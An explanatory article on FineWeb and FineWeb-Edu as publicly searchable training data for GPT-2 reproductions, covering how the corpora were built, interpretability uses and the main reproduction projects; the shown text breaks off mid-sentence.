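# FineWeb as known training data for interpreting GPT-2 reproductions

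## Why does it matter what text a model was trained on?

FineWeb is a public collection of English web text for training language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released it in 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) gives its size as 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3-trillion-token subset that a classifier rated as highly educational. Many people have used the two collections to train their own versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. OpenAI published GPT-2's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, but not the text it was trained on. Anyone can download and search the training text of a FineWeb reproduction, which makes it possible to investigate where the model's behaviour came from as well as how it works.

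### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process up to 1,024 at a time. Developers train such a model by feeding it long runs of text from a pretraining corpus (the text it first learns from) and scoring its predictions against the tokens that actually follow. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, the targets are the input shifted by one token, so no human has to label the text.

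Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, treat the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities. For a text $x$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithms of those factors:

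$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 at that point, the loss on that token is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. An optimiser shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the batch of text containing this sentence, then repeats this with the next batch. The parameters start as random numbers, so everything GPT-2 can do with the word "Poland" comes from shifts like these. The finished model contains no record of which page caused which shift.

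Researchers often quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss, because it is easier to picture. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.5 for their smallest model on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 37.5 corresponds to about the same uncertainty as an even choice among 37 or 38 words.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard, under which someone understands a mechanism if they can use that knowledge to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. The paper describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis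 about what each part does, and test it.

Single neurons are a poor choice of parts to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. At each token position, each layer of the smallest GPT-2 passes on a list of 768 numbers, called its activations. A feature is a direction in this 768-dimensional space that stands for some property of the text. For example, one direction might stand for "this passage is about a European country".

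To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its simplest form it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature, and the columns of $W_d$ (usually held to a fixed length) are the feature directions. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$. The first term penalises a bad copy of $x$ and the second penalises having many features on at once. On the last token of "The capital of Poland is", an SAE might rewrite the 768 numbers as a sum of a few dozen features, one of them for Poland and another for a sentence about to name a city.

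A common statistic for a feature is its activation density, the share of tokens in a text sample on which it is active. A feature that is active on 40 tokens out of 100,000 has a density of 0.04%. Density depends on the sample as much as on the feature. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared feature activation rates in GPT-2 and a smaller copy of it using 1,000 passages from TinyStories, a set of very simple short stories. TinyStories is a reasonable choice for comparing two models, but a feature for Polish geography would almost never be active on it, however often Poland came up in GPT-2's training. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure a feature's density on the text GPT-2 learned from.

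Features describe what the activations hold at one position. Attention heads move information between positions, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers. A well-known type, the induction head, predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. If an article mentions "Dr Zielinska" in its opening line and a later sentence begins with "Dr", an induction head raises the probability of "Zielinska". It can do this for a name that never occurred in training, so memorising names cannot explain the behaviour.

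A circuit is a group of such components that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example in GPT-2 handles sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 such prompts. About two dozen heads take part. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers use activation patching to test whether a head matters. They run the model on the original prompt and on a version with the names scrambled, paste the head's output from the original run into the scrambled run, and measure how far this restores the model's preference for the right name.

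### Why so much of this work uses GPT-2 small

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The original paper lists the smallest as 117 million, a figure that still turns up. Researchers usually call the 124-million-parameter model GPT-2 small. It is tiny by current standards, which is much of its appeal for interpretability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran their whole study on a single graphics processor.

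GPT-2 small also attracts researchers because they can build on past work. A newcomer can load ready-made SAEs, use software built for patching the model's attention heads, and check results against circuits that several independent groups have tested. Faumi and Sumanathilaka rank two of those circuits among the most causally validated in any language model. The model is also still heavily used, with about 10 million downloads a month in mid-2026 according to its Hugging Face page.

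GPT-2 is weak at recalling facts, though. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Radford and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest did no better than the 1.0% scored by a baseline that always returns the most common answer for the type of question. A given small model may not complete the sentence about Poland with "Warsaw", so researchers should test whether it does before asking why.

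### WebText, and how much of it is public

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on its own corpus, WebText. Radford and colleagues had tried Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, but found too much of it unintelligible. They wanted pages that people had already picked out, so they took every outbound link on Reddit with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval from other users. This gave 45 million links. They extracted the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, and left out links created after December 2017. They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap could complicate their analysis. The version they trained on had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They filtered out non-English pages, but a language detector still found 10 MB of French.

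So fewer than one link in five ended up as a document, and an outsider can't tell from the paper which ones did. The paper describes the last steps only as "de-duplication and some heuristic based cleaning". Penedo and colleagues list WebText's deduplication as unspecified, and OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* calls the cleaning undisclosed. Two careful people could therefore start from the same links and end up with noticeably different corpora.

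OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 in February of that year. OpenAI released the small model, code for generating text from it, and the paper, but withheld the full-size model's weights, the training code and the dataset, WebText, out of concern about misuse. It released the larger models in May, August and November, and described the November release as the final model release, but it never released WebText.

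Two partial records of WebText are available. Hugging Face's page links to a list of the 1,000 domains that contribute most to WebText, which can show that a newspaper's website was a major source but not which of its articles were included. The other is a download that, according to OpenAI's description, holds 250,000 documents from the WebText test set, while the models learned from the training set. It is easy to mistake for training text because OpenAI's May 2019 update called it "a subset of the WebText corpus used to train GPT‑2". One of the files also has "train" in its name, apparently because OpenAI meant it for training detectors of machine-written text.

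If OpenAI drew the sample at random, it still gives a fair idea of how common ordinary things were in the training text. It is about 3% as large as the corpus, so a phrase found in one WebText document in 10,000 should turn up in about 25 of the sampled ones. The sample is nearly useless for rare things. A phrase that occurs in 20 documents out of 8 million would, on average, appear in fewer than one sampled document, so its absence would mean very little.

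### OpenWebText, the lookalike

OpenAI had described most of how it built WebText, so others could build a similar dataset. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University collected Reddit links, downloaded the pages, extracted the text with Newspaper, and filtered out non-English pages and near-duplicates. Their dataset, OpenWebText, is close in size to WebText. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* lists 8,013,769 documents and about 40 GB of text.

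OpenWebText and WebText can have similar totals and still contain different documents. Pages change or disappear between downloads, and Gokaslan and Cohen had to choose their own rules for cleaning text and identifying duplicates. An article on Warsaw in OpenWebText may have been missing from WebText, or WebText may have contained an older version or several copies of it. Even with a perfect copy of WebText, one would need to know which 5% of the corpus Radford and colleagues held out to tune their models. OpenWebText is good evidence of the kind of text GPT-2 learned from, but it cannot establish that GPT-2 learned from any particular document.

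We also can't determine from the model alone whether a document was in its training data. An unusually low loss on the document isn't enough evidence, because a sentence like "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would have a low loss in any model that had learned the fact from other text.

### What known text lets one ask

If the original GPT-2 completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", a researcher can measure the probability of that answer, look for attention heads that carry information from "Poland" to the end of the sentence, and patch those heads to see whether they matter. The researcher needs only the model's parameters for this, but would also need the training text to answer questions about frequency, attribution and contamination.

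The simplest of these questions is how often two words, such as Poland and Warsaw, appeared together in the training text. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 makes a claim about frequency. On topics "highly represented in the data", such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time, and on technical or esoteric subjects it could do badly. The announcement gives no counts to support this, although OpenAI was able to count. Radford and colleagues report that the placeholder some benchmarks use for unknown words occurs only 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes. For a reproduction with a public corpus, anyone can count occurrences of "Warsaw", "Tallinn" and "Ouagadougou" and check whether the model's confidence, or the existence of a feature for each city, correlates with the counts.

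A count does not show which documents the model learned the answer from. A thousand hotel listings with a Warsaw address may have contributed less than one geography quiz, and the model may have learned the sentence pattern from pages about Berlin and Germany. Attribution means estimating how much each document contributed. It is perhaps most interesting when the model is wrong. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, the full-size GPT-2 answered California with a probability of 59.2%. Some pages in WebText presumably made that answer more likely, but nobody outside OpenAI can search for them. If a reproduction made the same mistake, a researcher could search its corpus for the likely sources, remove them, and retrain the model to see whether the answer changes. Retraining a model of this size costs money but is feasible.

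Contamination is the presence of test material in the training data. If a quiz used to test the model includes the Poland sentence, and the corpus contains the same quiz, the model may answer correctly by recall alone. Contamination also matters for interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues hold that an account of a mechanism should predict what the network does on arbitrary inputs, and a researcher who wants to test it on new inputs has to know which ones were not in the training data. OpenAI checked WebText for overlap with its own tests and reported that none of the 30 questions GPT-2 answered most confidently appear there. One of those questions was "Who wrote the book the origin of species?", but the check doesn't show how many pages of WebText state that Charles Darwin wrote the book. An outsider can neither repeat the check nor run it for a test written since.

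## What are FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and how were they made?

FineWeb consists entirely of pages from Common Crawl, the web archive that OpenAI rejected as a source for GPT-2. Hugging Face started from the whole archive, removed text it judged to be bad, and then published the rules and code it had used.

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and releases a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot holds 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's blog post on how it made the corpus. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, dating from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. Each snapshot is named by year and week, so 2013-48 is from the end of 2013. A page that stayed online for years can appear in dozens of snapshots.

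The amounts below are in GPT-2 tokens, the same units that a GPT-2 reproduction reads.

| Step | What it does | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Takes the main text out of each page's HTML | – |
| Base filters | Drop adult sites, non-English pages and low-quality or repetitive text | 36 trillion left |
| Deduplication | Drops near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion left |
| C4 filters | Drop short pages, placeholder text, code and cookie notices | about 7% removed |
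| Custom filters | Drop pages that consist mostly of lists, menus or repeated lines | about 22% removed |
| Masking | Replaces email and public IP addresses | 15 trillion left |

Hugging Face measured the two percentages on a single snapshot, 2019-18. They would reduce 20 trillion tokens to about 14.5 trillion, so they seem roughly right for the whole corpus.

### How Hugging Face decided what to keep

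Penedo and colleagues settled most design questions by experiment. To test a filter, they trained models on text with and without it and kept everything else the same. They call these runs data ablations. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters, followed the design of Meta's Llama models and used GPT-2's tokenizer. They trained it on about 28 billion tokens in the filter tests, and on 350 billion in some of the deduplication tests and the final comparisons. One random sample of text can be better than another by chance, so they trained two models on each version of the data, with different samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores.

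The scores came from eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation of a passage), ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). The team chose tests on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and varied little between data samples. Because the team judged text by whether it raised the average on these eight tests, a FineWeb model's score on any of them may partly reflect how the data was chosen.

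Hugging Face released the processing code and the more than 70 models from these experiments, with checkpoints at every 1,000 training steps, or roughly every 2 billion tokens. The models are about 14 times as large as GPT-2 small, but they could be useful for interpretability because many come in matched sets. A researcher could take two models that differ only in whether a certain filter was applied to their training data, and check whether a feature exists in both.

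### From web pages to plain text

Common Crawl offers each page in two forms. WARC files contain the full HTML, and WET files contain text that Common Crawl has already extracted. Penedo and colleagues found too much boilerplate, such as menus, in the WET files, so they extracted the text from the HTML themselves with trafilatura, an open-source program. After filtering and deduplication, snapshot 2019-18 gave about 254 billion tokens from the WET files and about 200 billion with trafilatura, but the model trained on the trafilatura text did better. Hugging Face says extraction is one of the most expensive steps and suggests WET files as a reasonable compromise for teams with less money.

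The base filters come next. A blocklist removes adult websites. Another filter removes pages that score below 0.65 for English on the fastText language classifier. Rules taken from DeepMind's MassiveText corpus remove pages with unusual word counts, too few common English words or too much repetition.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

The web contains many copies, such as news stories that appear on several sites or product pages that share a template. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so Hugging Face used MinHash to find them, which gives each document a short signature and compares the signatures.

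The procedure first splits a document into 5-grams, overlapping runs of five words. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" contains two, "The capital of Poland is" and "capital of Poland is Warsaw". The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of distinct 5-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function then turns every 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the procedure keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every 5-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents have the same minimum only if the 5-gram with the smallest number occurs in both, which has probability $s$.

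Hugging Face repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the 112 minimums into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. One bucket agrees with probability $s^8$, so all 14 fail to agree with probability $(1-s^8)^{14}$, and

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

The probability of a match is about 5% for $s = 0.5$ (where $s^8$ is about 0.004), about 77% for $s = 0.75$, and about 99% for $s = 0.85$.

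Suppose a website copies a 300-word article and adds 100 words of its own. The original has 296 5-grams (if none repeats) and the copy has 396, so $s$ is about 0.75, and both versions have roughly a one in four chance of staying in FineWeb. Hugging Face started from the recipe for RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus with a sharper cut-off because it uses 9,000 hash functions in 450 buckets of 20. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 would match less than 0.1% of the time there. Penedo and colleagues accepted a less sharp cut-off for FineWeb to save computing power and storage.

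The last step groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one at random from each. If A and B both match C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. This could cause problems with templated pages. Among thousands of hotel listings with nearly identical wording, a chain of matches might put listings for hotels in Warsaw and Kraków in the same cluster, and at most one of the two would be kept.

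MinHash removes repeated documents but does little about repeated facts. If 10,000 otherwise different pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it keeps all of them.

### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different snapshots

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all the snapshots together. They started with the most recent one at the time, 2023-50, and worked backwards, removing any document that matched one in a snapshot already processed. This cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots. After 350 billion tokens of training, a model trained on this data was barely better than one trained without deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. They had expected a clear improvement from deduplication.

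To find out why, the researchers looked at the 2013-48 crawl, from which deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the researchers read samples, they found more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the kept text.

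The order of processing may explain this result. If a page was online in both 2013 and 2023, the procedure kept the 2023 copy and deleted the earlier one. Most of the text left in 2013-48 therefore appeared in no later snapshot, and much of it was junk. The experiment is good evidence that the text kept from this old snapshot was worse than the text removed. It is weaker evidence for the team's broader hypothesis that deduplication helps when it removes clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents and does harm when it removes clusters of fewer than about 100.

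Hugging Face then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. The team also tried four lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, but all of them lowered the scores. One kept a single document per web address and removed 71.5% of the tokens, so each address had on average about three and a half copies before this step, measured by tokens. These copies weren't necessarily identical, because the text at an address can change between crawls.

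A count of "Warsaw" over all of FineWeb depends on both how many pages mention the city and how long those pages stayed online. Copies of the same page can also end up in both the training and validation text.

Exact repeats matter much less in a small sample. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case of 100 identical snapshots, each with 200 billion tokens. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document occurred only once. Under the same assumptions, about 5% of the documents in a sample of 10 billion tokens would have another copy in the sample. But the sample would still favour long-lived pages, because a page with 50 copies in the corpus is about 50 times as likely to be sampled as a page with one.

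### The remaining filters

By this point FineWeb had caught up with RefinedWeb, but models trained on C4, a much smaller Google dataset from 2019, still did better on some tests, particularly HellaSwag. Penedo and colleagues tried C4's filters on the 2019-18 snapshot, from which Google had built C4. The most effective single filter deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 filters together did better and removed only about 7%, so Hugging Face used those instead.

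One of the adopted rules drops any page that contains a curly bracket. Curly brackets are rare in prose and common in program code, which is probably one reason FineWeb contains little code. Hugging Face recommends adding another dataset when training a model to write code.

For its own filters, Hugging Face used the failed deduplication experiment as an example of bad text. The team computed more than 50 statistics on the globally deduplicated version of 2013-48 and on the better, separately deduplicated version, and looked for values that were much more common in the bad one. This gave 16 candidate filters, of which it kept three. They drop a page if

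- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.14% of tokens removed),
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.47% removed), or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73% removed).

Together they raised the average score by about 1%. The evidence for these exact thresholds is weak, because all 16 candidates scored between 42.0% and 42.9%, and with two training runs each, a difference of a tenth of a point could easily be chance.

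The documentation also has small inconsistencies. The paper's main text gives the threshold for duplicated lines as 0.1, but its appendix gives 0.01. The main text puts deduplication before the C4 and custom filters, while the paper's datasheet and Hugging Face's *FineWeb* dataset card put it after them. The order can change which pages survive, because deduplicating first may discard a copy that would have passed the filters and keep one that fails. For rebuilding the corpus exactly, the released script is a better guide than any of these descriptions.

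Finally, Hugging Face masked personal data. It replaced each email address with one of two dummy addresses, such as "email@example.com", and each public IP address with one of six fixed ones. It did not mask phone numbers because pattern matching produced too many false positives. A model trained on FineWeb may therefore learn to predict "email@example.com" very confidently, and any feature a researcher found for that address would be a by-product of the masking.

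### How a classifier selected FineWeb-Edu

To get training examples for the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from snapshot 2024-10 on a scale from 0 to 5. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, a third for introducing key concepts from a school curriculum, and a fifth for being outstanding teaching material. The prompt specifies primary and grade school to keep the model from giving top marks to research abstracts.

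Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a small regression model to predict Llama's score from an embedding, a list of numbers that an existing model computes from the page. The team rounded the predictions and kept pages that scored 3 or more. That removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* dataset card. A looser version with a threshold of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens. The card also reports that removing duplicates from FineWeb-Edu made no difference to benchmark scores, so the standard version still contains copies from different snapshots.

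Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82% at the threshold of 3. This overstates how well the classifier identifies educational pages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* page gives the full results for 46,867 test pages. Llama scored 4,339 of these at 3 or more, and the classifier accepted 2,679 of them, along with 834 that Llama had scored lower. Its precision (the share of accepted pages that Llama scored at 3 or more) is therefore 76%, its recall (the share of pages Llama scored at 3 or more that the classifier accepted) is 62%, and its F1 is 68%. The 82% is probably the average of this F1 and the F1 for rejected pages, which is 97% because most pages are easy to reject.

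Most of the classifier's mistakes were close to the cutoff, and 764 of the 834 pages it wrongly accepted had a score of 2. But it missed more than a third of the pages that Llama considered good enough. The test used Llama's scores as the correct answers, so it measures agreement with Llama, not with teachers. If a particular page about Poland is missing from FineWeb-Edu, that is weak evidence that the page was poor.

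The selection had a large effect on some benchmarks. After 350 billion tokens of training, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for the FineWeb model. The FineWeb-Edu model scored slightly lower on HellaSwag. Stricter thresholds raised scores further on tests of knowledge but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense.

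### What the selection does to topics and style

To compare topics, Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 documents from each corpus, grouped them by similarity and had a language model label the groups. FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of documents on education, history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business, entertainment, travel and real estate. Training on FineWeb-Edu rather than FineWeb therefore probably exposes a model to Warsaw more often in accounts of the Second World War and less often in hotel listings.

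They also measured the perplexity of the two 1.71-billion-parameter models on many kinds of text. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| GitHub code | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
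| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The team kept any overlap between the test texts and the training data to see how well each corpus covers each domain. Some of the differences may therefore come from test text that a model was trained on. This is more likely for Wikipedia, which is in FineWeb but not in WebText, than for tweets.

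The losses on informal text are large. Hugging Face writes in FineWeb's card that it avoided filters based on similarity to a "gold" source such as Wikipedia, because they remove too much text in some dialects. The FineWeb-Edu card repeats this passage, although Hugging Face used a machine-learning filter to make FineWeb-Edu. That filter scores educational value rather than similarity to Wikipedia, but the results for tweets suggest it has a similar side effect.

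Penedo and colleagues also counted how often words occur together in a 10-billion-token sample of each corpus. In FineWeb, "christian", "jewish" and "muslim" are all strongly associated with "dating", while "atheist" has almost no such association. Evidently, much of the text that mentions religions comes from dating sites. Such links are weaker in FineWeb-Edu, where "man" is associated with words like "king" and "war", and "woman" with "pregnancy" and "cancer". If a researcher found that a feature for Judaism in a model trained on FineWeb also responded to personal ads, these counts would offer a plausible explanation.

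### What a FineWeb record contains

Each FineWeb document comes with its web address, crawl date, snapshot name, the path of the Common Crawl file that contains the original page, an identifier, a language score and a token count. A researcher who finds a suspicious sentence can trace it to a website and the day it was crawled. The crawl date is when Common Crawl fetched the page, which may be years after it was written.

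The example in Hugging Face's dataset card is a recipe page crawled on 15 October 2021. Its address contains the words "peanut-butter-and-jam-creme-brulee", but the text is a 69-token description of a peanut-flavoured cream that omits the dish's name, ingredients and method. A model trained on FineWeb is trained only on the text field, so it could not have learned the dish's name from this record. Searching the training text for "brulee" would also miss the recipe, although searching the web addresses would find it.

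Recent snapshots also contain more text that a chatbot may have written. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was about constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. It is hard to think of another reason for so sudden a change, although people use these phrases too. Hugging Face also trained two models on each snapshot, 192 in total, and some snapshots gave much worse results than others. It checked whether changes in the most common web addresses or leaked test questions could explain the differences, but found no conclusive explanation.

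### Versions, licence and removals

FineWeb has changed several times since its release.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | April 2024 | First release |
| 1.1.0 | May 2024 | Reprocesses 11 snapshots after a bug in deduplication; adds April 2024 |
| 1.2.0 | January 2025 | Adds 8 snapshots, from May to December 2024 |
| 1.3.0 | January 2025 | Restores about 400 billion missing tokens in 9 snapshots; removes certain domains |
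| 1.4.0 | July 2025 | Adds 6 snapshots, from January to June 2025 |

Version 1.4.0 has 110 snapshots and 18.5 trillion tokens. Two people who trained models on FineWeb may have used noticeably different text if they used different versions, and a search of today's version for a 2024 model's training data could return pages that weren't in that data. Hugging Face keeps the earlier versions available, so this problem is avoidable if the people who trained the model recorded which version they used.

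Hugging Face removed domains in version 1.3.0 after a cease-and-desist notice. The dataset card doesn't name them, but comparing the web addresses in versions 1.2.0 and 1.3.0 should reveal them if the older version is still intact. People can also ask Hugging Face to delete their personal information. Deleting text from the dataset doesn't change models that have already trained on it.

The corpus has an Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone use and share it if they credit the source, subject to Common Crawl's terms of use. The licence covers the collection as a database, but not the copyright in the individual pages, and some publishers object to Common Crawl having their pages. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, had demanded that Common Crawl stop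 collecting its members' protected content and delete what it already had. Common Crawl says that it complies with removal requests made in good faith. According to PPC Land, its lawyer replied to one such request in December 2024 that about half of the content was gone, but this doesn't show that Common Crawl had deleted anything.

If Common Crawl deleted a page from its archive, FineWeb would still have its copy of the text. But the file path in the record would no longer lead to the page, and nobody could check the HTML for what trafilatura had left out, such as the name of a recipe.

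## Can one say exactly what a GPT-2 reproduction read, and when?

For some GPT-2 reproductions, one can identify which web pages the model was trained on at each step. This requires the run's FineWeb sample, the script that tokenized it, and the version of the training code that the run used. Many published models come with only some of these.

### The main reproductions

Most reproductions on these corpora trace back to Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla who writes small, readable programs for training language models. One of these programs, llm.c, trains GPT-2 in about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. Willison (2024) describes its best-known run in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. In May 2024, that run trained the 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb in 90 minutes, using a server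 with eight A100 graphics processors.

Larger versions cost more, but still little by research standards. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers a later llm.c run on eight of the newer H100 processors, which together rented for $28 an hour.

In June 2024 Karpathy published a video, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, along with its code, build-nanogpt. That code uses FineWeb-Edu, while llm.c uses different data, although the video's contents list describes llm.c as equivalent but faster. "Karpathy's GPT-2 reproduction" could refer to either one, so finding its training text depends on knowing which is meant.

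*modded-nanogpt*, a project run by Keller Jordan, is a contest to speed up the llm.c run. Contestants train a model on eight H100s until its loss on FineWeb validation text is 3.28 or lower, which matches Karpathy's model and corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. The llm.c baseline takes 45 minutes on this hardware. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at 3 minutes in January 2025 and at 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026 a group of Yale students submitted a run of 81.2 seconds, which one of them describes in a blog post (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from Recursive, a company that automates AI research, reports 77.5 seconds for its system's version, compared with a previous best of 79.7 seconds in June.

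Differences of a second or two between run times mean little unless both runs were timed on the same machine. When djdumpling and his classmates ran the earlier record code on a rented server with eight H100s, it took 85.9 seconds, about four seconds longer than the official time.

Karpathy's nanochat, from 2025, trains a small chatbot from scratch. According to Willison, the model had about 561 million parameters at launch and was trained on about 24 GB of text from FineWeb-Edu. The project's leaderboard measures how long a run takes to match the original GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. In January 2026, Karpathy said this took nanochat about three hours and cost 73 dollars, compared with roughly 43,000 dollars for the original training in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

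That result still used FineWeb-Edu, which Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* lists among the reasons for the lower cost. In March 2026 the project switched to ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia. programmerraja's guide to the code, *Nanochat*, shows the data path starting from 400 billion tokens of ClimbMix. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists a result of 1.65 hours on 14 March, after the switch. FineWeb-Edu is the wrong corpus to search for a nanochat model trained with the default settings since the switch.

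### The same loss after different amounts of text

The speedrun sets a fixed final loss, so a faster method can reach it with less data. According to an early description of the project, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the llm.c trainer reached a loss of 3.2847 after 10 billion tokens, and Jordan's variant reached 3.2818 after 5 billion. A user who follows the instructions copied by Trendshift downloads only the first 800 million training tokens.

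Suppose a phrase occurs in 1,000 documents of the 10-billion-token sample. The llm.c model was probably trained on nearly all of them, but a speedrun model trained on the first 800 million tokens would have seen about 80. Two models with a validation loss of 3.28 may therefore have had very different chances to learn a rare fact. The estimate of 80 assumes that the documents are in random order, which a researcher can check from the snapshot names in the FineWeb records. If the early files come mostly from a few snapshots, the number could be quite different.

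### From documents to training sequences

Downloading all of FineWeb to train a small model would be wasteful. Hugging Face publishes smaller samples of it. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a paper on mixing training datasets, describes one of these, FineWeb-10BT, as a random sample of about 10 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu has a sample of the same size.

The scripts in llm.c and build-nanogpt go through the sample one document at a time. They convert each document to GPT-2 tokens and put an end-of-text token in front of it to separate it from the previous one. They then join the tokens into one stream and cut it into shards, files of 100 million tokens each. The first shard is for validation, and the rest are for training.

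GPT-2 has fewer than 65,536 different tokens, so each one fits in two bytes. A shard takes up about 200 MB and the whole sample about 20 GB. Users can also skip these steps and download finished shards, as Karpathy recommends in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. The finished shards contain only token numbers, without the original web addresses, crawl dates and snapshot names.

The training program's data loader cuts the stream into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a step of 524,288 tokens contains 512 sequences. The cuts ignore document boundaries, so a sequence may begin halfway through a hotel listing, continue with a complete recipe and end in the middle of an article about Poland. In the original GPT-2 design, the model can use the hotel listing to predict words in the recipe. It has to learn that the end-of-text token marks the earlier text as irrelevant.

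The position of a cut can also affect what the model learns from a sentence. For example, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" has six tokens if each word counts as one. If all six fall within one sequence, the model predicts "Warsaw" with "Poland" in its context. If a new sequence starts at "is", the model has to predict "Warsaw" from "is" alone, and it learns almost nothing about Poland from this copy of the sentence. A search for the sentence would still count this copy as one occurrence.

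This hardly matters for one or two sentences in a large corpus, because most cuts fall elsewhere, but it matters more to someone tracing a particular document. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a later improvement to the speedrun called "Document Alignment", which makes training sequences start at the beginning of a document instead of at every 1,024th token. The arithmetic below doesn't apply to runs that use it.

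### Finding the text read at step 10,000

At 524,288 tokens a step, 10 billion tokens last for about 19,073 steps. After 10,000 steps, the model has trained on

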